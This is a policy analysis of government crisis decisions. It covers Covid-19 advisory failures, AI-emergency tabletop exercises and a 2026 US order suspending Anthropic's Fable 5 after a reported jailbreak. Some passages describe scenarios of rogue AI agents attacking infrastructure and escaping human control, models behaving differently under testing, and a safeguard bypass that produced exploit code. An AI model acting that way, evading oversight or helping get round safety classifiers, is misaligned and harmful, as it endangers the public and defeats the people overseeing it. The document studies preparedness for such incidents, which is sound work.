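The evidence for social pressure is fairly weak. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) maintains that debate and challenge within SAGE made its advice as robust as the urgency and limited data allowed. People who took part in SAGE have an interest in saying so. However, its members changed their minds quickly after 13 March, which suggests that they were not defending a position for the sake of unity.

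The chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told Hallett's inquiry that he and his colleagues tended to appoint experts they already knew. Leon Danon, a member of SAGE's modelling subgroup, said that modellers from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the subgroup and that this made its advice less robust. People with similar training tend to make similar assumptions, even if they argue freely.

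The advisers also relied on the same late and incomplete count of cases. Suppose three teams each have a 20 per cent chance of error. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, but if the errors all come from one faulty count that they share, all three will be wrong 20 per cent of the time, and their agreement is no more reliable than one team's answer. A minister who hears that three teams agree cannot tell which is the case without asking where each got its data. The same would apply after an AI incident if three security firms had analysed the same logs from the developer.

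The best evidence concerns what ministers asked of their scientists. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told Hallett that his subgroup was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear to him that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". Ministers were waiting for the scientists to say which measures were necessary, but the scientists were waiting to hear which ones ministers would consider. Hallett found that the government had not stated its aims or its limits clearly. Some of its modelling requests were too specific for the data to support, and others were so vague that the scientists had to clarify them before starting work.

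The scientists' agreement looked stronger by the time their advice reached ministers. SAGE's formal output was its minutes, which gave a single view of the science. It adopted this practice to spare ministers from contradictory advice, after a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic recommended a "unified, rounded statement". Whitty explained that the minutes should indicate the spread of opinion where there was one. But a busy minister will tend to remember the central view, and Whitty and Vallance, who presented it, agreed with each other on the vast majority of occasions. The practice therefore made it harder for ministers to notice how uncertain the advice was.

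Hallett recommends a register of experts, with open calls for applicants. This might have broadened the modelling group, though Whitty warned that very large meetings leave less time for challenge. It would have done little about Edmunds's problem, which could only be solved by somebody senior telling the modellers in February to work out what a lockdown would do, whether or not anyone thought the public would accept it.

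### The cabinet and Downing Street

According to Hallett, the UK government often sidelined its cabinet, and the culture at the centre was "toxic and chaotic". Markson (2025) reports in *Covid Inquiry* that she laid most of the blame on Johnson and his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, and thought the culture made advice and decisions worse. It also made senior officials harder to recruit. According to the BBC, Cummings has rejected her report.

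The UK government repeatedly changed its structure for making decisions about the pandemic. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), which reproduces part of the inquiry report's summary, says that COBR suited the first response to an emergency but could not manage a long one. In mid-March the government set up several new ministerial groups, and for about two months Vallance was unclear how scientific advice reached them. In May it replaced them with one committee for strategy, another for operations and a taskforce of officials. He thought this system let the government "ask better questions".

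The UK's four governments faced the same virus with much the same scientific advice but made decisions differently. Comparing them is therefore a rough test of whether a calmer Downing Street and a proper cabinet would have acted sooner. Hallett's findings on autumn 2020 are the most useful for this comparison, because by then the devolved governments depended less on London.

| Government | Who decided | What it did in autumn 2020 |
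|---|---|---|
| UK, for England | Downing Street, often without the cabinet | It imposed weak restrictions despite warnings, then a national lockdown on 5 November. |
| Scotland | A small group of ministers | It quickly imposed strict local measures, and cases grew slowly enough to avoid a nationwide lockdown that autumn. |
| Wales | The full cabinet, mostly by consensus | It received advice to tighten restrictions on 5 October and began a two-week "firebreak" on the 23rd. |
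| Northern Ireland | A politically divided executive | It introduced a four-week lockdown on 16 October, although its advisers wanted six. |

The Welsh cabinet was fully involved and still took 18 days to act on the advice it received, while a small group of Scottish ministers acted quickly. This suggests that bypassing the cabinet was not the main reason for delay in England, although four cases can't establish a rule and the virus was not equally widespread in all four nations. All four governments, not just Johnson's, had also acted late in the spring. A full cabinet may be more useful for raising matters that a small group overlooks, such as the effect of school closures on children.

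### Sweden's expert agency and South Korea's preparation

Swedish government agencies have a good deal of independence from ministers. The government left much of the response to the Public Health Agency and its chief epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, who relied mainly on voluntary measures. The official commission that reviewed the response found some of the same faults as Hallett. Cyprus Mail's *Sweden acted too slowly as pandemic swept country commission finds* (2021) quotes the commission as criticizing a "slowness of response" and saying it took "far too long" to expand testing.

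According to the final summary published by the Swedish government (2022), ministers depended too one-sidedly on the agency's assessments, for which one person, its director-general, was ultimately responsible. The Local reports that ministers did not try to take the lead until the end of October 2020, and that the commission thought they should have consulted other experts. The health minister rejected that criticism. Although Britain had a committee of many scientists and Sweden had an agency headed by one person, both governments ended up with one main account of the science and no easy way to question it.

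According to Euronews (2022), the Swedish commission credited the voluntary approach with preserving more personal freedom than in many other countries, but thought Sweden should have taken stricter measures in February and March. Its summary adds that such measures would have "bought more time for overview and analysis", which is the argument for an interim measure.

Deaths alone would be a poor guide to which system worked better, because how people lived and behaved also affected the result. Bloomberg's *Swedish Covid Inquiry Finds Fault With Nation's Initial Response* (2022) notes that Sweden had one of the lowest levels of excess mortality in Europe over 2020 and 2021. But the Swedish government's *Sweden in the pandemic* (2021) cites phone data showing that people moved around much less in March 2020 even before the agency asked them to work from home. The commission criticised a slow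 start despite a relatively good result, so outcome bias is less of a worry here than in most inquiries.

South Korea differed mainly in what it had done before the pandemic. In 2015 an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, infected 186 people there and killed 38. State auditors found that officials had defined close contacts too narrowly and named the affected hospitals too slowly. The country then changed its laws to let health officials trace patients through phone and card records and to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, officials asked companies to develop a test. Regulators approved the first one about a week later.

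The Korean officials probably acted faster because they recognised the problem and already had the legal powers and contacts they needed, not because they deliberated better than the British. Their fast response reduced patients' privacy, because officials published details of patients' movements. They were also partly lucky that the new disease resembled the last one. Similarly, laws passed after one AI incident will help less if the next involves a different kind of system or harm.

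### When a crisis lasts for months

In the earlier model of delay, every hour of waiting does the same harm, but in an epidemic each hour does more harm than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong choice does 100 units of harm, that the chance of error starts at 40 per cent and halves every week, and that the first day of waiting does 1 unit of harm. If every later day also does 1 unit, the best delay is about two weeks. If the daily harm doubles every three and a half days, the best delay is less than five days, even though the evidence improves just as quickly.

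Acting quickly is also less dangerous in a long crisis, because a government has time to correct an early mistake. Ministers could have restricted large gatherings in late February and lifted the ban in March if the virus had turned out to be mild, but they could not undo the infections that occurred while they waited. Early restrictions do harm some people permanently, so this argument supports limited measures with a review date more strongly than it supports an early lockdown.

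More time and better data did not automatically correct the British government's mistakes. By September 2020 it had widespread testing, six months of experience and a better committee system, so ignorance cannot explain its delay that autumn, though it partly explains the one in March. On 21 September, SAGE called for a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, but England's second national lockdown began more than six weeks later. As Reicher and Drury point out, the idea that people would tire of restrictions came up again as a reason to wait. Hallett thinks an earlier circuit breaker could have shortened the second lockdown or even made it unnecessary.

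The governments did better in 2021. When the Delta variant appeared that March, all four postponed some of their planned reopening so that more people could be vaccinated first. Hallett credits them with learning from the earlier lockdowns. She is more cautious about the second half of the year, when they relied on vaccines to keep the number of deaths tolerable. She says the results would have been disastrous if the vaccines had worked less well, or if the Omicron variant that winter had been as severe as earlier variants.

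## Simulated AI emergencies and government exercises

Governments and research organisations use invented emergencies to rehearse for AI crises, because few cabinets have had much practice with real ones. British ministers, by comparison, had a year of real pandemic decisions to learn from when the Delta variant arrived in 2021. Most AI rehearsals are tabletop exercises, in which players take official roles, hear news of a crisis and discuss what to do.

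### Six choices for a cabinet

If an AI incident reached a cabinet, ministers would probably have six things to settle, all of which depend on technical facts.

| Choice | What ministers need to know | How a guess could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI cause the event? | Whether the victims' network records match the model's own record of its instructions and actions | Ordinary malware, a criminal using a model and a model acting without instructions can leave similar traces. |
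| Which systems should stop? | Which version did the harm, and which products give people access to it | Ministers suspend a harmless model that hospitals rely on. |
| Who can stop them? | Where the model is running | The developer obeys the order, but copies continue on machines it does not control. |
| What evidence does the developer hold? | Which logs exist, when the developer deletes them and what a shutdown would erase | The shutdown destroys the only record of what the model did. |
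| Whom should the government tell? | Who else has the same weakness, and whether a warning would help attackers exploit it | A public warning reaches criminals before the power companies have repaired their systems. |
| When may service resume? | What caused the behaviour, and which test would fail if the fault remained | The model passes a test that never recreated the conditions of the incident. |

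In an AI emergency, ministers can't sensibly choose what to suspend until they have some idea of what caused the harm, but suspending the wrong thing may erase the records they need to find the cause. The developer will probably have most of the facts, and it has a commercial interest in what ministers conclude from them.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents in which human oversight fails to restrain an autonomous AI. The study, for the American research organisation RAND, finds no clear threshold for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that models may behave differently in tests, which makes it harder to know when service can safely resume.

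The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a five-level scale of warning signs. The third level requires consistent patterns across different deployments, so officials could use the scale to track a problem that builds over months, but would struggle to rate a single event on the first day. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a shutdown order will achieve little, and the government will depend on defences it has already built.

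### What players did

RAND has run hundreds of AI simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Some researchers define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Usually, 10 to 16 players spend two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They don't need to prepare. A facilitator presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, then moves the story forward, usually making the crisis worse.

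*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one such game. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) launched the attack without human control and have spread around the world. The four groups had 50 players in total: seven current or former senior government officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts.

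The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They realised that these responses were incompatible and looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that attackers might have entered.

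Smith and colleagues call these options "no-regret", but that label overstates how safe the second is, because a suspect data centre may also host a hospital's records. The players themselves asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society.

All four groups wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they did not know which ones those were or whether the government could do it. With nothing better available, players used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors, which names whole sectors, such as energy, but not the specific machines to shut down. After learning that an AI was responsible, players suggested counterattacks that ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Two groups also discussed what to ask of the public and disagreed about whether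 civilians should destroy dangerous machines.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, an invented model that the players' own government had funded. The officials spent time debating whether this was a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold. They could not check how dangerous the model was, so they relied on its developer, much as Irish ministers had relied on the banks. Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, and the officials lost their leverage over the first company.

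Similar disputes over technical facts came up in other RAND games. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six runs of a game in which an American company claimed to have reached AGI while China was racing towards it. Players who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action that would have bypassed normal government procedures. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, ran ten exercises on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. Players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

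Exercises with several countries add coordination problems. FDD (2026), an American think tank, describes a NATO exercise in which some players gathered in Poland and others joined from home. The teams struggled to synchronise their responses across time zones, and one observer complained that ministries "work beside each other but not with each other".

Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that began in 2018, covers a longer period. Players act as the United States, China and AI companies competing to build powerful AI. Facilitators who had overseen 43 games reported that these races were often destabilising. The game is therefore more useful for studying how rivalry might lead to an emergency than for studying the first hours of one.

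The Robot Insurgency players kept several explanations in mind, which is encouraging but may not be realistic. In the real crises that Hermann and Dayton studied, one view of the problem dominated whenever policymakers were surprised and short of time. The players knew from their briefing that the cause was uncertain, and no real lives were at risk. A calm two-hour game may therefore make officials seem better at handling uncertainty than they would be in a real emergency.

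### What the organisers recommend

RAND's reports mostly describe what players wished they had. Note-takers recorded the discussions, and analysts later decided which issues had mattered most. Smith and colleagues do not report each group's final recommendation to the president, so the groups' decisions cannot be scored on the five tests of coherent technical policy.

Some of the lessons were built into the scenario. Players in Robot Insurgency concluded that a government must be able to trace an attack quickly, but the organisers had withheld the culprit's identity and offered suspects who would require opposite responses. The exercise is therefore not evidence of how long tracing a real attack would take. The European exercises are more informative because officials apparently discovered that their agencies had never assessed how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks.

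The organisers also recommend measures that no group tried. In the seven games behind RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to attacks on AI infrastructure, and they struggled to identify the source and respond in time. The report's recommendations include retraining workers and teaching the public about AI, which may be good ideas, but the games did not test them. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports on a full-day exercise held with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. The report calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to act immediately.

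The people who write scenarios tend to have views about AI. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control, and donors to their research include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both longstanding funders of work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings. But the choice of scenario still limits what players can learn. In every run of Robot Insurgency the culprit was a rogue AI, so no group could find out that it had overreacted to an ordinary criminal attack.

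The players were also unrepresentative of ministers. Many took part because they already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, and the Societal Warfare players included law students. None of them risked losing an election or being sued by a developer. In the European scenario, acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company, but the officials playing it did not suffer the political damage themselves.

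Girven, who works on the RAND series, says the games add "structured feedback" to a field that is still largely speculative. The games can reveal how officials reason and what they don't know. They can't establish whether a measure would stop a real AI system, because the organisers decide how the simulated one behaves.

### Two rehearsals for a pandemic

Britain and the United States each rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic shortly before Covid-19, so the exercises can be compared with what happened.

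Exercise Cygnus involved more than 950 people from the British government, the health service and local agencies over three days in October 2016. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic, when a vaccine was on order but had not arrived. Ministers attended mock meetings of COBR. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, later told Hallett's inquiry that he had refused to approve emptying intensive care units for lack of staff. The official report concluded that Britain could not cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic and identified social care as a particular weakness. By June 2020 officials had completed only eight of its 22 detailed recommendations, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away.

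The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and many hospitals. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus back from China, and the planners projected 586,000 American deaths. Federal agencies were unsure which of them was in charge. States did not know how to request supplies, and the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. All these problems returned in 2020. In March the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the federal emergency agency, while hospitals were running short of masks.

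British officials had more than three years to act on Cygnus before the first wave of Covid-19. American officials had about five months after the draft report on Crimson Contagion, which was not long enough to rebuild a supply chain.

Both exercises predicted shortages and confusion better than they predicted leaders' decisions. Cygnus began after influenza had already spread across Britain, so ministers did not practise trying to stop it. The exercise may have strengthened the assumption that a pandemic could only be managed, which would help explain why nobody had prepared a mandatory lockdown by March 2020. An AI exercise that starts after the culprit is known could similarly leave ministers unprepared for the hours they would spend identifying the culprit.

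These two cases probably make exercises seem better at predicting emergencies than they are. People remember Cygnus and Crimson Contagion because a pandemic followed, and they forget the many exercises about emergencies that never came.

### When practice helps

Some evidence suggests that exercises improve a real response. On 17 December 2019, South Korean health experts worked through a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. They developed a procedure for identifying the virus and used it when suspected coronavirus cases appeared the next month. One practical result of Cygnus was that officials drafted an emergency pandemic bill, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020.

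This suggests exercises help most when they produce something people can use, such as a testing method or a draft law. Recommendations that still need staff and money are easy to postpone. After an AI exercise, officials could keep a list of who can switch off each major model and phone those people to check it.

The evidence is still weak. South Korea had also changed its laws after MERS, so it might have responded almost as quickly without the December exercise. A better test would compare similar agencies in the same emergency, only some of which had rehearsed. Even then, agencies that make time for exercises may be better run in general.

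*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that the AI industry is also preparing for the aftermath of a major incident. Part of the planning is about how to educate Congress afterwards, according to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware). In a real emergency, company executives may therefore arrive with a prepared account of what happened and what the government should do, while ministers are hearing about the technical issues for the first time.

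Britain plans its largest home defence exercise in decades for 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain to test readiness for hybrid attack* (2026) reports that it will last several days, involve ministers and hundreds of officials, and simulate threats including cyberattacks, disinformation and sabotage. Langford (2026), in *Britain's biggest home defence drill named Albiston Shadow*, adds that officials will use it to test the updated Government War Book. Several days with real ministers should reveal more about fatigue and coordination than a two-hour game can. However, the scenario is secret, and ministers will practise questioning an AI developer only if it includes one.

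## The United States order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. By that night nobody could use them. Unlike players in an exercise, the officials had to deal with a developer that disputed the facts and could lose customers. Neither side described any attack carried out with the models, so the officials were responding to a risk of harm.

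Most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the story. Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares and wanted its models back on sale. The officials who briefed reporters, mostly anonymously, wanted to defend their decision. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026) warned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that almost everything in the public record was second-hand.

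### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying system that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check users' requests to it and block any that look like hacking. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

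Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found what they considered a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials about something else. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays a Politico investigation, reports instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback.

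The times below are in Eastern Time and come from these two accounts and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), The Decoder and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| When | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy tells the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, about the jailbreak. | Nolan |
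| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies contact senior officials. | Axios |
| Friday 12 June | The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, calls a meeting of senior White House officials. | The Decoder |
| About noon | Officials first contact Anthropic about speaking to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. | A person close to Anthropic, in Hindustan Times |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
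| About 1.15 p.m. | Amodei joins the discussions, which run to three calls. | A person close to Anthropic, in Hindustan Times |
| 5.21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives. | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5. | Axios |

### Ninety minutes or hours of requests

NDTV quoted a senior White House official as calling the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person familiar with Anthropic's position told Politico that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the company had received only a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat.

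David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a fuller version of the government's case on 13 June. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" after he refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

Much of this is compatible. If the 90-minute deadline was set at 1 p.m., it expired at 2.30 p.m., and the Commerce Department sent its letter almost three hours later. Officials could have spent the afternoon pleading with Anthropic after giving it the ultimatum. However, The Decoder counts the 90 minutes from the letter instead of the phone call, which would move the deadline to about 6.50 p.m. Axios also reports that officials spoke to Anthropic for hours "early Friday", which is hard to reconcile with a first contact at noon.

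According to Anthropic's timeline, officials set the deadline shortly before they first spoke to Amodei, so they had not heard his technical objections when they decided that the models should come down. He spent the calls arguing that they had misunderstood the jailbreak. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports an official's later complaint that the two sides seemed to "speak in different languages".

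A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government might never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused Fable 5 for the weekend while engineers from both sides examined Amazon's findings. The company may have feared that a pause would look like an admission, but it would have done far less damage than what followed.

### A narrow bypass or a serious exposure

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic's statement of 12 June described the weaknesses as minor and already known, and did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post of 30 June, mentions the code.

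By then the company had tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable models found the same weaknesses, and all eight models it tested for the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker who used Amazon's technique for these tasks gained nothing they could not already get from other models.

Outside specialists broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Most of the signatories had probably not seen the report, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems.

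Sacks replied that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. His argument assumes that the technique unlocked Mythos's dangerous abilities, but nobody has publicly shown that it did. Anthropic's tests show only that what Amazon obtained was ordinary, and a more skilled attacker might have got further with the same technique. However, Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

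Officials may also have had reasons that they did not give the company. Semafor, citing one person, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* reports a claim by Senator Mark Warner that Mythos broke into almost all of the classified systems at the National Security Agency (NSA) within hours, in an authorised test by the agency. Warner said the head of the NSA, which handles electronic spying and helps protect government networks, told him this on 11 June. No government agency has confirmed the claim. If true, it would explain why even a small weakness in Fable 5's safeguards alarmed the White House.

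The two sides also disagreed about how much evidence the government shared. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, but it had also heard about the problem from Amazon and had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the order. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter, reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, based on a copy that Reuters saw, reported that it warned the models might reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere. Both reports can be right if the letter named a legal ground but gave no facts to support it.

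### Which technical experts saw the evidence

An unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had reviewed Amazon's findings with the NSA, which believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. Critics have claimed that no reporting showed officials consulting the government's own technical experts before the order, which is too strong in the NSA's case. But the account comes from one anonymous official in an administration that needed to justify itself, and the NSA has published nothing to support it. The official also did not say whether anyone had checked if other models could do the same.

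The government's specialists in testing AI models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. None of the accounts of 11 and 12 June mentions them. NDTV's list of officials in the talks includes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and one of his under secretaries, but nobody from CAISI. Its staff may have advised their superiors privately. According to Anthropic, they had tested Fable 5's original and new safeguards by 30 June and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". It is unclear when they tested the original ones.

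Government experts had probably examined the model before the launch too. Anthropic says it worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, but Axios's source said only that the government did not object. Officials complained that Anthropic had not waited for a clearinghouse under President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June. But that order made cooperation voluntary, so it is hard to see what formal approval the company could have obtained.

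On this evidence, the NSA probably saw Amazon's findings before the order, but nobody has shown publicly whether CAISI did. Someone with the relevant prompts could probably have tested Amodei's main argument that afternoon by running them on a rival model.

### Why a rule about nationality shut everyone out

Lutnick sent an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department can send one unusually quickly because it does not have to consult the public or write a general rule. He cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a power in the export regulations over goods or technology that might reach foreign military intelligence.

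American law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even inside the United States. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic gave any "foreign person" anywhere access to the models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement covered users in allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Knowing a user's location would not have been enough, because a French engineer in Chicago counted as foreign. The only safe way to obey was to switch off the models for everyone. Checking would have been easier for Mythos 5, which had few customers, but a trusted American company might still employ hundreds of foreign engineers.

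The government probably intended the global shutdown. Both sides say officials already wanted Fable 5 taken down before they sent the letter. Export law let them compel something close to that, although the order's text would have allowed every American to keep using both models.

It is doubtful whether export law reaches this far. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), raises several difficulties:

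- The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights, the numbers that training produces.
- In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely was not an export. A user of Fable 5 sends a question to a server and receives an answer, and never gets a copy of the model.
- Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
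- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from all of them.

Courts never settled these points. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It withdrew its claims after the government rescinded the order, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). A future administration could therefore use the same instrument without knowing whether it is lawful.

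### Eighteen days to a reversal

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the talks continued for two more weeks. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. He also exempted foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, which removed much of the difficulty with nationality. The controls on Fable 5 remained. Mythos 5 was the less protected version, so releasing it first makes sense if the government's main concern was who could use the technology.

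The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

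Lutnick said the two sides had worked together to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Both sides could present the outcome as a success, but the public evidence does not show that users became much safer. The new classifier blocked one way to obtain a capability that at least eight other models also had.

### The order against the five tests

The order does poorly on the first of the five tests of coherent technical policy, having the right target. If officials were worried about what Amazon had found, restricting Fable 5 was not enough, because other models that could produce the same results remained available. Jassy had told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. If officials were instead worried about Chinese access to Mythos, restricting both Anthropic models was more reasonable, but fixing Fable 5's jailbreak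 would not have solved the problem. Officials should not be blamed for failing to foresee tests that Anthropic finished later, but Amodei had told them on the day that other models could do the same.

The order worked largely because Anthropic could not apply it only to foreign users. A jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign spy, and restricting access by nationality does not repair the safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to identify every foreign user within minutes, everyone else could still have exploited the alleged flaw under the order.

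ClearanceJobs (2026) quotes a commentator, Krell, who counted "three contradictory positions" on the same technology. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the NSA had an exemption to keep using Mythos, and Commerce had now restricted the consumer version. The NSA's and Commerce's positions conflict less than he suggests, because governments often use technology that they would not let foreigners have. The Pentagon's position is harder to reconcile with the NSA's. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, pointed to another inconsistency: the bureau that stopped Fable 5 was permitting exports of advanced AI chips to China.

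The Pentagon's designation also raises doubts about the motive for the June order, because it followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that in August a federal judge found the earlier measures to be unlawful retaliation, but in September a divided appeals court sided with the Pentagon in a separate case. Neither court ruled on why Lutnick acted in June. The dispute may also have made officials less willing to believe what Anthropic told them.

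As written, the order was not feasible, because Anthropic could not check nationality in the time allowed. Instead, it shut the models down completely in less than five hours. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models, though the company may have needed some of those engineers to investigate the jailbreak.

The order only partly provided for its own revision. Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, and Sacks said publicly that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once the company had fixed the jailbreak. But the controls applied "until further notice", with no review date and no written standard for what would count as a fix. They ended reasonably quickly, but this depended on negotiation.

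### The case for stopping first

The officials' best defence is that they took a fast, reversible step when they could not tell how great the danger was. The warning came from Amazon, which had invested billions in Anthropic and stood to lose if Anthropic's models came off the market. Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so its motives were mixed, but at least five other companies had raised concerns too. The NSA reportedly considered the problem serious. If the technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos, attackers could have spent the weekend using it to find weaknesses, and switching off the model on Monday would not have erased what they had learned.

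The shutdown, by contrast, interrupted two products that were three days old, so few customers could have depended on them yet. Anthropic's other models stayed online. Officials say they first offered the company a chance to act voluntarily. They lifted the controls on both models within three weeks.

This argument could hold even if a true exposure was unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each day of shutdown does 1 unit of harm and each day of leaving a truly exposed model online does 50. Shutting the model down is then the better choice if the chance that it is truly exposed is above 2 per cent. On that Friday evening, an official who had just heard the NSA's view could reasonably have thought the chance was much higher.

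The same calculation makes the length of the shutdown harder to defend. Once technical staff had compared Fable 5 with other models, the estimated chance of a true exposure should have fallen, perhaps so far that the shutdown was no longer worthwhile. The controls also took a tool away from people who defend networks. A better interim order would have suspended Fable 5 for everyone for 72 hours, left the trusted users of Mythos 5 alone and required CAISI to report before the suspension could continue. It is unclear whether any existing law would have allowed this, which may be why officials used export controls.

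That no attack followed does not settle the argument. The shutdown may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

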